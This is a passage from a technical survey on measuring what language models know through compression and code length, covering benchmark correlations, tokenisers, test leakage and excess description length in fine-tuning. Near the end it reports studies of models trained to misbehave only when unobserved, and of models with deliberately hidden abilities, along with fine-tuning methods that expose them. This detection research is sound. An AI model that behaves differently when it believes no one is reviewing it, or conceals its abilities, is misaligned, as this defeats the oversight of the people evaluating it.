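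This check is incomplete because a stronger model can infer more from the same clues. A better check would use texts with the same kinds of answers, but about events after the model's training data ended. The model couldn't have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how much the context contributes by itself. That rate would probably be low for answers such as the name of a little-known bassist.

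Models trained to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. With thinking, the frontier models recalled all but 11% to 12% of the facts. The models had no outside tools, so a model that reached the right name by thinking must have stored either the fact or enough related information to work it out.

With thinking, models recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues take the difference as a sign that thinking mostly helps models retrieve stored facts. This is plausible, since the questions need no chain of reasoning, but facts that a model can't complete even with the original text are also likely to be the hardest to infer.

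Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 percentage points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones. A wrong answer to a plain question is therefore weak evidence that a current model lacks the information, especially for rare facts.

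### Choosing a reading

The direct probability of a text works best when the candidates are natural sentences that differ by a word or so. It is also safer for small models and base models, which may not handle questions well. When the candidates differ in length, style or wording, those differences also affect their probabilities, and asking a capable model for a verdict usually works better. In *Inside-Out*, asking for a verdict worked better for facts even in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The internal classifier ranked answers best, but it needs labelled examples and access to activations, and there is still no control for what it learns from the labels.

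This has a practical consequence for scoring prompts. Researchers who want to know whether a prompt brings out a fact could use the model's verdict on the answer as the target text, instead of the answer itself. A prompt that told the model to approve everything would then score well, so they would also need to measure the verdict on wrong answers:

verdict score = bits saved on "correct" after a right answer − bits saved on "correct" after a wrong answer

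A prompt that raised approval of both answers equally would score zero. A prompt that stated the fact would still score highly.

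## Compression scores compared across released models

Researchers can also compare released models by measuring how many bits each needs to encode the same large body of ordinary text, such as news articles or program code. They then check whether the models that need fewer bits do better on benchmarks. These studies don't test what a particular prompt reveals about a model. But if needing fewer bits didn't go with greater ability even across whole models, a prompt's saving in bits would be a doubtful sign of knowledge.

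In these studies, "compression" means encoding text losslessly with a model's predictions. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for the information about the input that a model's internal activations leave out.

### Bits per character

Since bits per token aren't comparable between models with different tokenisers, many of these studies divide by the number of characters instead:

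bits per character = code length of the whole text / number of characters

*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) gives figures that rank two models differently depending on whether bits are counted per token or per byte. On a mixture of books, webpages, code and papers, Llama-3.1-8B predicted slightly better per token, needing 2.822 bits against 2.868 for Qwen3-8B-Base. But Qwen's tokens are longer, averaging 4.23 bytes against 4.11, so it did slightly better per byte, with 0.679 bits against 0.687. The comparison is approximate because each model read the first 1,024 of its own tokens, and so a slightly different stretch of text.

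Some researchers divide a text's total code length by its number of bytes, and others by its number of characters. The two counts are nearly the same in English, but *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) points out that the standard encoding takes about two bytes for an Arabic character and three for a Chinese or Hindi one. Published perplexities can differ for a similar reason. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares two evaluation programs that compute the same total code length for a text but report different perplexities because they divide the total by different units.

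### The correlation with benchmarks

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tested 31 public models, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. The researchers collected at least about 100 million characters each of webpages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. They took the newest text available, from June to October 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, since a longer context makes text easier to predict.

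Averaged over all the benchmarks, the correlation between bits per character and score was −0.93. A value of −1 would mean that the scores fell exactly on a straight line, and the sign is negative because fewer bits are better. The correlation was −0.951 for TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, −0.890 for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and −0.881 for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Most models already scored above 80% on HellaSwag, which left little room for differences.

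For MMLU, the researchers showed each model only the question and counted the option it assigned the highest probability as its answer. The MMLU score and code length are therefore both computed from the model's probabilities, which could strengthen the correlation between them. This can't explain the whole result, because the correlation was even stronger for TriviaQA, where models write out their answers.

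The correlation also depended on the type of text. It was much weaker between maths scores and compression of webpages, or between knowledge scores and compression of code. For MMLU, it strengthened to −0.930 when textbooks replaced webpages. The amount of text mattered less, and about 3 million characters were enough for a stable result.

Later work on code found a curve instead of a straight line. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer code models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs in several languages. For compression, they used 17 million characters from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. The logarithm of the score followed a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956:

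log(score) = a − b × bits per character

Cutting the bits by a fixed amount therefore always multiplies the score by the same factor. If one cut raised a score from 20% to 25%, the next cut of the same size would raise it to about 31%. The curve had about half the fitting error of a straight line. Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result by noting that a short stretch of the curve looks almost straight. The curve can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%.

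Each model received a little extra training on answer formats before testing, using 4,995 examples. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, had given 136 answers on one benchmark that no code could be extracted from, and this training cut the number to one. The models' original benchmark scores had partly measured whether they used the expected format, which compression scores on ordinary programs don't measure.

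### Leaked text

If a model's training data contains benchmark questions, its score rises without a matching improvement in compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* checked for this by examining the 20% of tokens in each test example to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even these tokens were easy to predict, the example had probably appeared in the training data. The check suggested that Alibaba's Qwen models had trained on questions from the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, including some MATH test questions. The paper excluded the three Qwen models from its maths correlation, and all three generally scored higher than their compression predicted.

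DeepSeek's code models also did better than predicted on two programming benchmarks. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained them on private data similar to the tests, but had no reliable way to check. The correlation can't show whether a model beat the prediction because of leaked test questions, training on similar tasks, or an ability that compression doesn't measure.

The text used to measure compression can also leak into training data, and a model that has memorised a text needs very few bits to encode it. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, reduce this risk by regularly collecting newly published text. Their latest comparison uses 7,000 samples from July 2026, in 14 categories. They warn that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a text is new to a model, because earlier copies may exist and developers don't always state when their training data ends.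 The samples also become less useful with age, as developers can train new models on them.

### How much of the correlation is model size

Tan and colleagues tested 80 base models and found a rank correlation of −0.884 between MMLU accuracy and compression of scientific papers and code. They express compression as a percentage of the text's original size, so 10% means 0.8 bits per byte. But larger models usually do better at both compression and exams. For a model with P billion parameters, this formula predicts the percentage for all the text together:

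compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

It gives 8.5% for a model with a billion parameters and 7.1% for one with 8 billion, and it accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models. The study doesn't report how well compression predicts MMLU among models of the same size.

Once we allow for model size, compression scores could predict MMLU accuracy anywhere from hardly at all to quite well. For a rough calculation, we can treat all these figures as ordinary correlations. If size correlated at 0.92 with accuracy, the correlation between compression and accuracy would nearly vanish after allowing for size. If size correlated at 0.80 with accuracy, a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude would remain.

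Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that pooling results from models of different sizes can be misleading. An earlier study by Tao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.989 between bits per character and another score meant for comparing tokenisers. Its 56 results came from models of several sizes, and the larger models did better on both scores. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

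The *Uncheatable Eval* results also hint that model size matters a great deal. The correlation between compression scores and MMLU scores ranged from −0.853 to −0.883 across nine kinds of technical text, so compression of program code predicted exam scores about as well as compression of scientific papers. This would be surprising if the correlation mainly reflected knowledge of the exam subjects.

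Compression scores reflect more than a model's size. Tan and colleagues found that, after allowing for size, models that did unusually well on code also tended to do well on scientific papers (correlation 0.838), while performance on code and news was almost uncorrelated (−0.015). Which of two models compresses better can also depend on the type of text. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B compressed English fiction better than Qwen3-8B-Base (9.69% against 10.21%) but C++ code worse (3.91% against 3.63%).

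### Bits that don't affect the answer

The tokeniser affects bits per byte even before the model is trained. If an untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of 16,384 the same probability, each token takes 14 bits. With tokens that average four bytes, the model scores 3.5 bits per byte. An untrained model that gives every single byte the same probability scores 8. The first score is lower because the tokeniser was built from common sequences of letters, so it already contains some information about the language.

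Schaeffer and Koyejo tested whether this matters after training, using models that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. They measured bits per byte on the questions and reference answers from four benchmarks. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores ranged from +0.02 for a grammar test to −0.30 for maths problems. The models had similar abilities, and their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated training runs would, so the correlations are probably weak partly because of noise. But a measure that works well across models of very different ability may be of little use for choosing between similar ones.

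For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo could also calculate which bits varied. They split the code length of the correct answer into three parts:

code length = format + decision + rendering

The format part is the number of bits needed to give one of the listed options at all. The decision part is the number needed to choose the correct one, and the rendering part is the number needed to word it in a particular way. In the earlier test with the letters A to D, an unprompted answer took 6 bits, 4 for format and 2 for decision. Each letter has only one wording, so rendering added no bits. Accuracy among the four letters depends only on the probabilities used to calculate the decision part.

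The analysis covered 49 released models on four benchmarks and scored answers by either the option's letter or its text. In all 16 comparisons, format accounted for most of the difference in code length between tokenisers. A prompt's repair of the prior can likewise shorten the format part of the code without helping the model choose between the options.

### What post-training does to code length

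*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* includes only base models, because post-trained models learn to predict replies to requests instead of arbitrary text. Yuan and colleagues measured what post-training does to a score that combines compression with computing cost:

information capacity = (uncompressed bits per token − code length per token + offset) / log2(computation per token)

The offset is a constant that gives models of different sizes in the same family similar scores. For Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion parameters, the base version scored 0.176 and the instruction-tuned version 0.160. If the computation per token stayed the same, this drop corresponds to about 0.59 more bits per token, from 2.61 to 3.20. That is slightly more than the gap of 0.55 bits per token between the Llama base models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters on the same text.

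Post-training usually improves reasoning and instruction following, so this increase in code length doesn't mean that Seed-OSS became less capable. Ranking a base model against a post-trained one by compression would penalise the post-trained model for training that made it more useful. Comparing two post-trained models is also unreliable, because one may have had heavier post-training. Yuan and colleagues found larger losses in recent models and attribute them to more sophisticated methods, including reinforcement learning. Mixing instruction examples into Seed-OSS's original training barely changed its score, from 0.17633 to 0.17628.

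Using the base versions avoids this problem, but similar base models can lead to very different finished models. The four models in this table compressed the Python code in *Uncheatable Eval* to between 4.7% and 5.1% of its original size. Yuan and colleagues took the scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from the developers' reports, and those scores are presumably for post-trained versions.

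| Model | Python compression, base version | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.82% | 25.7 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 5.04% | 57.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.74% | 57.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.84% | 61.6 |

Gemma compressed Python better than Hunyuan but got less than half Hunyuan's benchmark score. Yuan and colleagues cite the benchmark scores as support for their measure, which also ranks Gemma far below the other models on code. However, their measure depends mostly on how much text each token covers (the correlations are above 0.98), so Gemma's low rank may reflect its tokeniser more than its ability to predict code.

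### Confidence and accuracy

Code length also depends on how confident a model is, which can change without affecting its answers. Changing the temperature setting, for example, makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme but keeps them in the same order. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7, Qwen3-8B-Base's code length rose from 2.868 to 3.169 bits per token, which is worse than the 4-billion-parameter version's 3.026 at temperature 1. But the larger model's most probable token stayed the same at every position, so always choosing that token would have given identical answers.

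A more accurate model can therefore have the longer code length. Veličković and colleagues analyse yes-or-no questions on which a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If it is right on a share a of the questions, then:

average code length = −a log2(c) − (1 − a) log2(1 − c)

| Model | Accuracy | Probability of chosen answer | Average code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.60 | 0.854 bits |
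| B | 75% | 0.75 | 0.811 bits |

Model B is more confident and less accurate than model A, but it needs fewer bits because its confidence matches how often it is right. Model A is underconfident. If it gave its answers a probability of 0.8, its code length would fall to 0.722 bits with no change in accuracy.

Their theorem about perplexity is about a different problem, where an average hides a mistake. In their task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s, followed by a stop mark, and must copy it. They assume that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, and that its method of representing positions in the text meets a technical condition, as most current methods do. The model always writes its most probable symbol, and its probabilities stay far enough above 0 to limit how many bits a single mistake can add. There must also be an endless string whose opening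 symbols the model copies correctly, however many it is given, always giving the right symbol a probability that exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed margin.

Earlier work by Pasten and colleagues showed that changing one symbol in a long enough input hardly affects such a model's predictions. Suppose the model can copy 1,000 zeros, giving each a probability of 0.999, and we change one zero in the middle to a 1. The model still writes 1,000 zeros, so its copy is wrong. The changed symbol adds about 10 bits to the score, but the other 999 together add only about 1.4 bits. The average is 0.011 bits per symbol, close to the 0.001 for the string it copies correctly. The gap shrinks further with longer strings, and if the model predicts the original string with complete certainty, both averages approach zero.

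The theorem shows that a low average can accompany a wrong answer, but not how often this happens with ordinary text. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. The mistake would be easier to see in the total code length, which rises from 1.4 to 11.4 bits. Bits saved by a prompt are also a total, so averaging affects them less, although a 10-bit difference could easily go unnoticed in a long document.

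Another of their experiments shows when code length is likely to be a misleading measure of accuracy. They trained a transformer to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, average code length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst code lengths. Some copies had come to assign very high probabilities to their answers, so each mistake on these longer strings added many bits to the code length. Schaeffer and Koyejo similarly conjecture that compression indicates intelligence only when a model's predictions are already close to the true distribution of the data. When the predictions are not close, they suggest measuring directly whether the model can pick the right continuation from plausible wrong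 ones.

### Models that outsiders can't score

All these comparisons use models whose weights researchers can download and run. Many commercial services don't return probabilities, and researchers can't score their own text with a service that returns them only for the tokens its model writes.

Partial access to a model's probabilities can be enough to score a short answer. Suppose a service lists the 20 most probable tokens, with their probabilities, at each position of a reply. If the correct answer is a single token on the list, its code length is known. If it isn't on the list, at least 20 other tokens are at least as probable, so its probability is at most 1/21 and its code length is at least 4.4 bits, but could be much more. A prompt might reduce the code length from 30 bits to 10 without the answer ever appearing on the list.

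Some developers release downloadable weights only for the post-trained version of a model. Yuan and colleagues give OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4 as examples. Outsiders can measure how well these versions predict text, but they can't tell how much of a poor result comes from post-training.

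## Fine-tuning experiments that separate drawing out from teaching

A prompt that names a planet and a prompt that describes it can save the same number of bits in one model. Only a second model that lacks the astronomy would show which prompt supplied the answer. Released models are poorly suited to this comparison because outsiders rarely know exactly what each one has learned. Researchers can make the second model themselves by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task. They can teach a skill to one of two copies of a model, then train both on a task that requires the skill and measure how much information each takes in.

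### Counting bits while a model learns

Donoway and colleagues base their count on sequential coding. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and agree on every detail of how to train it. Both have the same list of questions, but only Alice has the correct labels. She encodes the first label using the model's probabilities, so sending it takes as many bits as its code length. Both then train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next label. After the last label, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him the weights.

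Some of the bits Alice sends reflect uncertainty that training doesn't remove. Excess description length (EDL) leaves these out by subtracting what the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

EDL = total code length of the n training labels, each measured just before the model trains on it − n × the finished model's average code length on new labels

The table gives invented code lengths, in bits, for six questions with four options each.

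| Label | Model that knows the subject | Model that doesn't | Either model, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| Six new labels, finished model | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| EDL | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0 |

With real labels, both models start at chance and finish at 0.2 bits per label, so testing them before and after training wouldn't distinguish them. But training added only a third as much information to the model with prior knowledge of the subject. Random labels give an EDL of zero because learning them doesn't help predict new ones. Too much training on them can make EDL negative. If the model became overconfident and needed 3 bits for each new label, EDL would be 12 − 18 = −6.

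Using new labels for the subtraction matters because a model that had memorised the six random training labels would need almost no bits for them. Subtracting its code length on those labels would therefore count nearly all 12 bits as learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does subtract the finished model's code length on the training labels, to estimate how many bits it takes to describe that model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a difference of this kind is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, measured against the parameters that the training method tends to produce.

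EDL also depends on how the model is trained. Training software usually processes examples in batches, and every label in a batch is measured before the model updates. If all six labels were in one batch, each label would take 2 bits in both models, giving both an EDL of 12 − 1.2 = 10.8, whatever they knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues note that a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, can also increase the total even if the model ends up equally good. They recommend using the same training method throughout a comparison.

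### Rules, coverage and format

One label can be enough to identify the rule behind a task. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules for a task with yes-or-no labels, and only one of them predicts "yes" on a particular question. A "yes" label then has probability 1/8, so it takes 3 bits to send, and it identifies the right rule. A "no" label takes only 0.19 bits and rules out one rule, so the average for this question is 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues state that one example can add at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is 1 bit here, but this limit applies to the average, and a surprising label can exceed it.

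Those 3 bits help on every later question. If the rules split evenly on most questions, each label took 1 bit before the model found the rule and takes none afterwards, so 3 bits of information save 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain how very little training can draw out an ability. In their account, the model only has to identify which of its existing abilities the task calls for. Their example is "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies.

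Teaching a new ability takes more examples than drawing out an existing one because there is more to learn. In another toy case, a task has many equally common parts, and the model learns each part the first time it sees an example of it. EDL per example rises until there are about 1.8 examples for every part, or about 179 examples for a task with 100 parts, and then falls as later examples repeat what the model has seen. When training draws out an existing ability, the first few examples provide almost all the information the model needs, so EDL per example falls from the start.

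Learning the answer format can produce the same curves as drawing out or teaching an ability. In the earlier test with the letters A to D, an answer took 6 bits, 4 for the format and 2 for the choice. If one example teaches the format and the model learns nothing else, EDL jumps to 4 bits and stays there, while accuracy among the four letters remains at chance. EDL per example falls from the start, as it does when fine-tuning draws out an ability. But if the model learns the format steadily over ten examples, EDL per example climbs to 2.2 bits before it falls, which looks like teaching. Random letters as labels would produce the same curves, so EDL is zero for random labels only if the model already knows the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

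### Training a handful of parameters

In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and co-authors limited the information directly by training only a few of a model's parameters, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. If full fine-tuning raised a score from 20% to 60%, for example, closing half the gap would mean a score of 40%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held for different tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. These parameter counts are upper limits, since a better choice of parameters might do as well with fewer.

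A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each could hold 3,200 bits. At the 0.68 bits per byte that Qwen3-8B-Base needed for ordinary text, that is enough to encode about 4,700 characters of English, or roughly 800 words. Training probably uses only a small part of this capacity, but the capacity limit alone doesn't show that the model learned nothing new from fine-tuning.

Some of the gap may also come from format, and the model could close much of it by learning to answer in the expected form. That would still show that the model had the ability, but we would learn little from the early gains about how hard it is to draw out anything beyond the format.

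### Teaching the skill first

*Bits That Count* (2026) uses EDL to compare drawing out with teaching on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Drawing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring the model to a large part of its maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues' theoretical paper, which outlines the experiments, lists Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B.

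In the most important experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, then measured EDL on the target task. The first round of training reduced the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the curve of EDL per example from the teaching pattern to the drawing-out pattern. This is much stronger evidence than comparing two released models, which differ in many other ways. However, the first round might also have made the model familiar with numbers or the answer format. Teaching another copy an unrelated skill in the same format would show how much this matters.

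In a second control, the researchers shuffled the labels, and EDL fell almost to zero. Shuffling keeps the format and the frequency of each answer but breaks the link between questions and answers. This suggests that little of the EDL in these experiments came from learning the format or which answers were common.

The experiments also measured how much information a limited set of trainable parameters could take in before performing clearly worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for drawing out and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. With 10,000 trainable parameters, that is about 100 to 1,000 bits for drawing out and over 10,000 bits for teaching.

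Storage capacity doesn't easily explain these limits, because parameters that can store 1 bit each when a model learns something new should be able to store as much when it learns nothing new. Morris et al. (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, so at 0.1 bits the parameters would be less than 3% full. This comparison is rough because the estimate is for whole models, not small updates. The lower limit may reflect how little information the task required. Donoway et al. say the theoretical basis for the thresholds remains an open question.

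### Finding hidden tendencies

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also controlled what models had learned beforehand, but they looked for tendencies instead of skills. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in different ways, such as endorsing bad reasoning, but only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the reply. They trained five control copies to behave well in all cases. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the misbehaving copies from the controls.

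The researchers then trained all the copies on 450 blatant examples of the misbehaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the copy with the hidden tendency showed the behaviour more strongly than its control. Updating too few parameters taught the models nothing, and updating too many made the difference disappear.

The controls may have exaggerated the difference, because their training had discouraged the behaviour in the same situation that triggered it in the other copies. A second test avoids this problem by comparing the ordinary Qwen3-14B with seven models made from it by the developers of AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Training 10% to 20% of the parameters in an adapter, a small set of numbers added to a frozen model, most clearly separated the seven models from the original. However, Kane and colleagues chose the seven partly for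 how clearly they showed their behaviour, and have not established how often the method misses a tendency or gives a false alarm.

### Whether few bits mean the model already knew

Suppose we train a model to answer every question with the third word of the question. It has probably never followed this rule before, but a few examples or a one-sentence instruction should be enough to teach it. EDL would be small and EDL per example would soon fall, just as if the model had already known the rule. The model already knew what words are and how to copy them, so it only had to learn which word to copy. A small EDL therefore shows that what the model had to learn was short to describe, given what it could already do.

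Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a definition that handles this case:

information in the model about a task = length of the shortest program that does the task without the model − length of the shortest that does it with the model

Both programs have to reach the same chosen score. A dozen characters of Python, or about 100 bits, can pick out the third word of a question, so the model can't contain much more than 100 bits of information about that task. But a program that solved school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long, so if a short program that uses the model can solve them, most of the information must be in the model.

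As with Kolmogorov complexity, researchers in practice find only upper bounds on these lengths. To prove that a model contains a lot of information about a task, they would also need a lower bound on the length of the program without the model. It seems safe to assume that this program is long for maths or translation, but it may not be for a narrow task made up for an experiment.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the sizes of programs for maths, translation and instruction following with SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 models. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes gave strong performance. But pretrained models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. So a pretrained model can need a very large update to bring out an ability that is within its reach. It's then unclear whether to call the update drawing out or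 teaching.

The size of the update needed to draw out a skill also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is far too little information to teach arithmetic, so the result is good evidence that the model already had nearly all the necessary skills. Yet supervised training of fewer than 100 parameters barely improved on the original model, so someone who had tried only that method might have concluded that the skills were missing.

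In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) fine-tuned models with adapters, then compressed each adapter to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement. The number of bits needed for the same three datasets varied across seven models, and so did the datasets' ranking by bits. We would expect this if the models had different prior knowledge, but the compression method also affects the result. At about 1 bit per number, two methods with nearly the same numerical error kept 3% and 86% of the improvement.

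In another experiment from the same paper, each maths question in the training data came with the right final answer but with worked reasoning from a different question. Training on this data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the adapter then raised accuracy to 82.9%, higher than before training. The mismatched reasoning can hardly have taught the model how to solve those questions, so the gain probably came mostly from skills it already had.

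Conversely, needing many bits is even weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and Kane and colleagues could bring this out in single replies by training a small share of an adapter's parameters. Teaching it to answer English questions in Greek to a similar degree required training at least 25% of them. Gemma can presumably write Greek well, but it lacked the habit of replying in Greek to someone who writes in English.

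### Using the method on prompts

EDL measures how much information a model takes in, while bits saved measure how much a prompt helps. Evidence that the model already had an ability requires both a small input and a large benefit. For a prompt, the input is its length in bits, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues put on the same scale as training data and parameter updates. A short prompt that saves many bits on many varied answers is similar to a small update that closes much of a performance gap, and the same objection about simple new rules applies.

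Sequential coding also works without training. A researcher can add solved examples to the prompt one at a time, measure the code length of each label before adding it, and subtract the code length of new labels measured with all the examples in the prompt. The result may differ from the count from fine-tuning. Chlon and Huang cite a 2025 study in which models given new knowledge in a prompt drew several kinds of inference from it more flexibly than models fine-tuned on the same data.

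EDL is of little use for isolated facts. Learning where one musician was born doesn't help predict another's birthplace, so a model could memorise a long list of birthplaces and still have an EDL near zero. We can, however, measure bits saved on a single birthplace or proof. The thresholds in bits per parameter don't apply to written prompts, which have no trainable parameters.

A model may have an ability even if a prompt fails to bring it out. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models with abilities they had hidden and found that, on a coding task, only fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities of the most resistant models.

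Teaching the skill first is the control that transfers best to prompts. A researcher could teach made-up facts to one copy of a model, teach unrelated facts in the same format to another, and score the same prompt on both. A prompt that states a fact should work in both copies, while a hint should work mainly in the copy that learned the fact. The researcher would need to compare the final code lengths as well as the bits saved, because the copy that already learned the fact may have fewer bits left to save.
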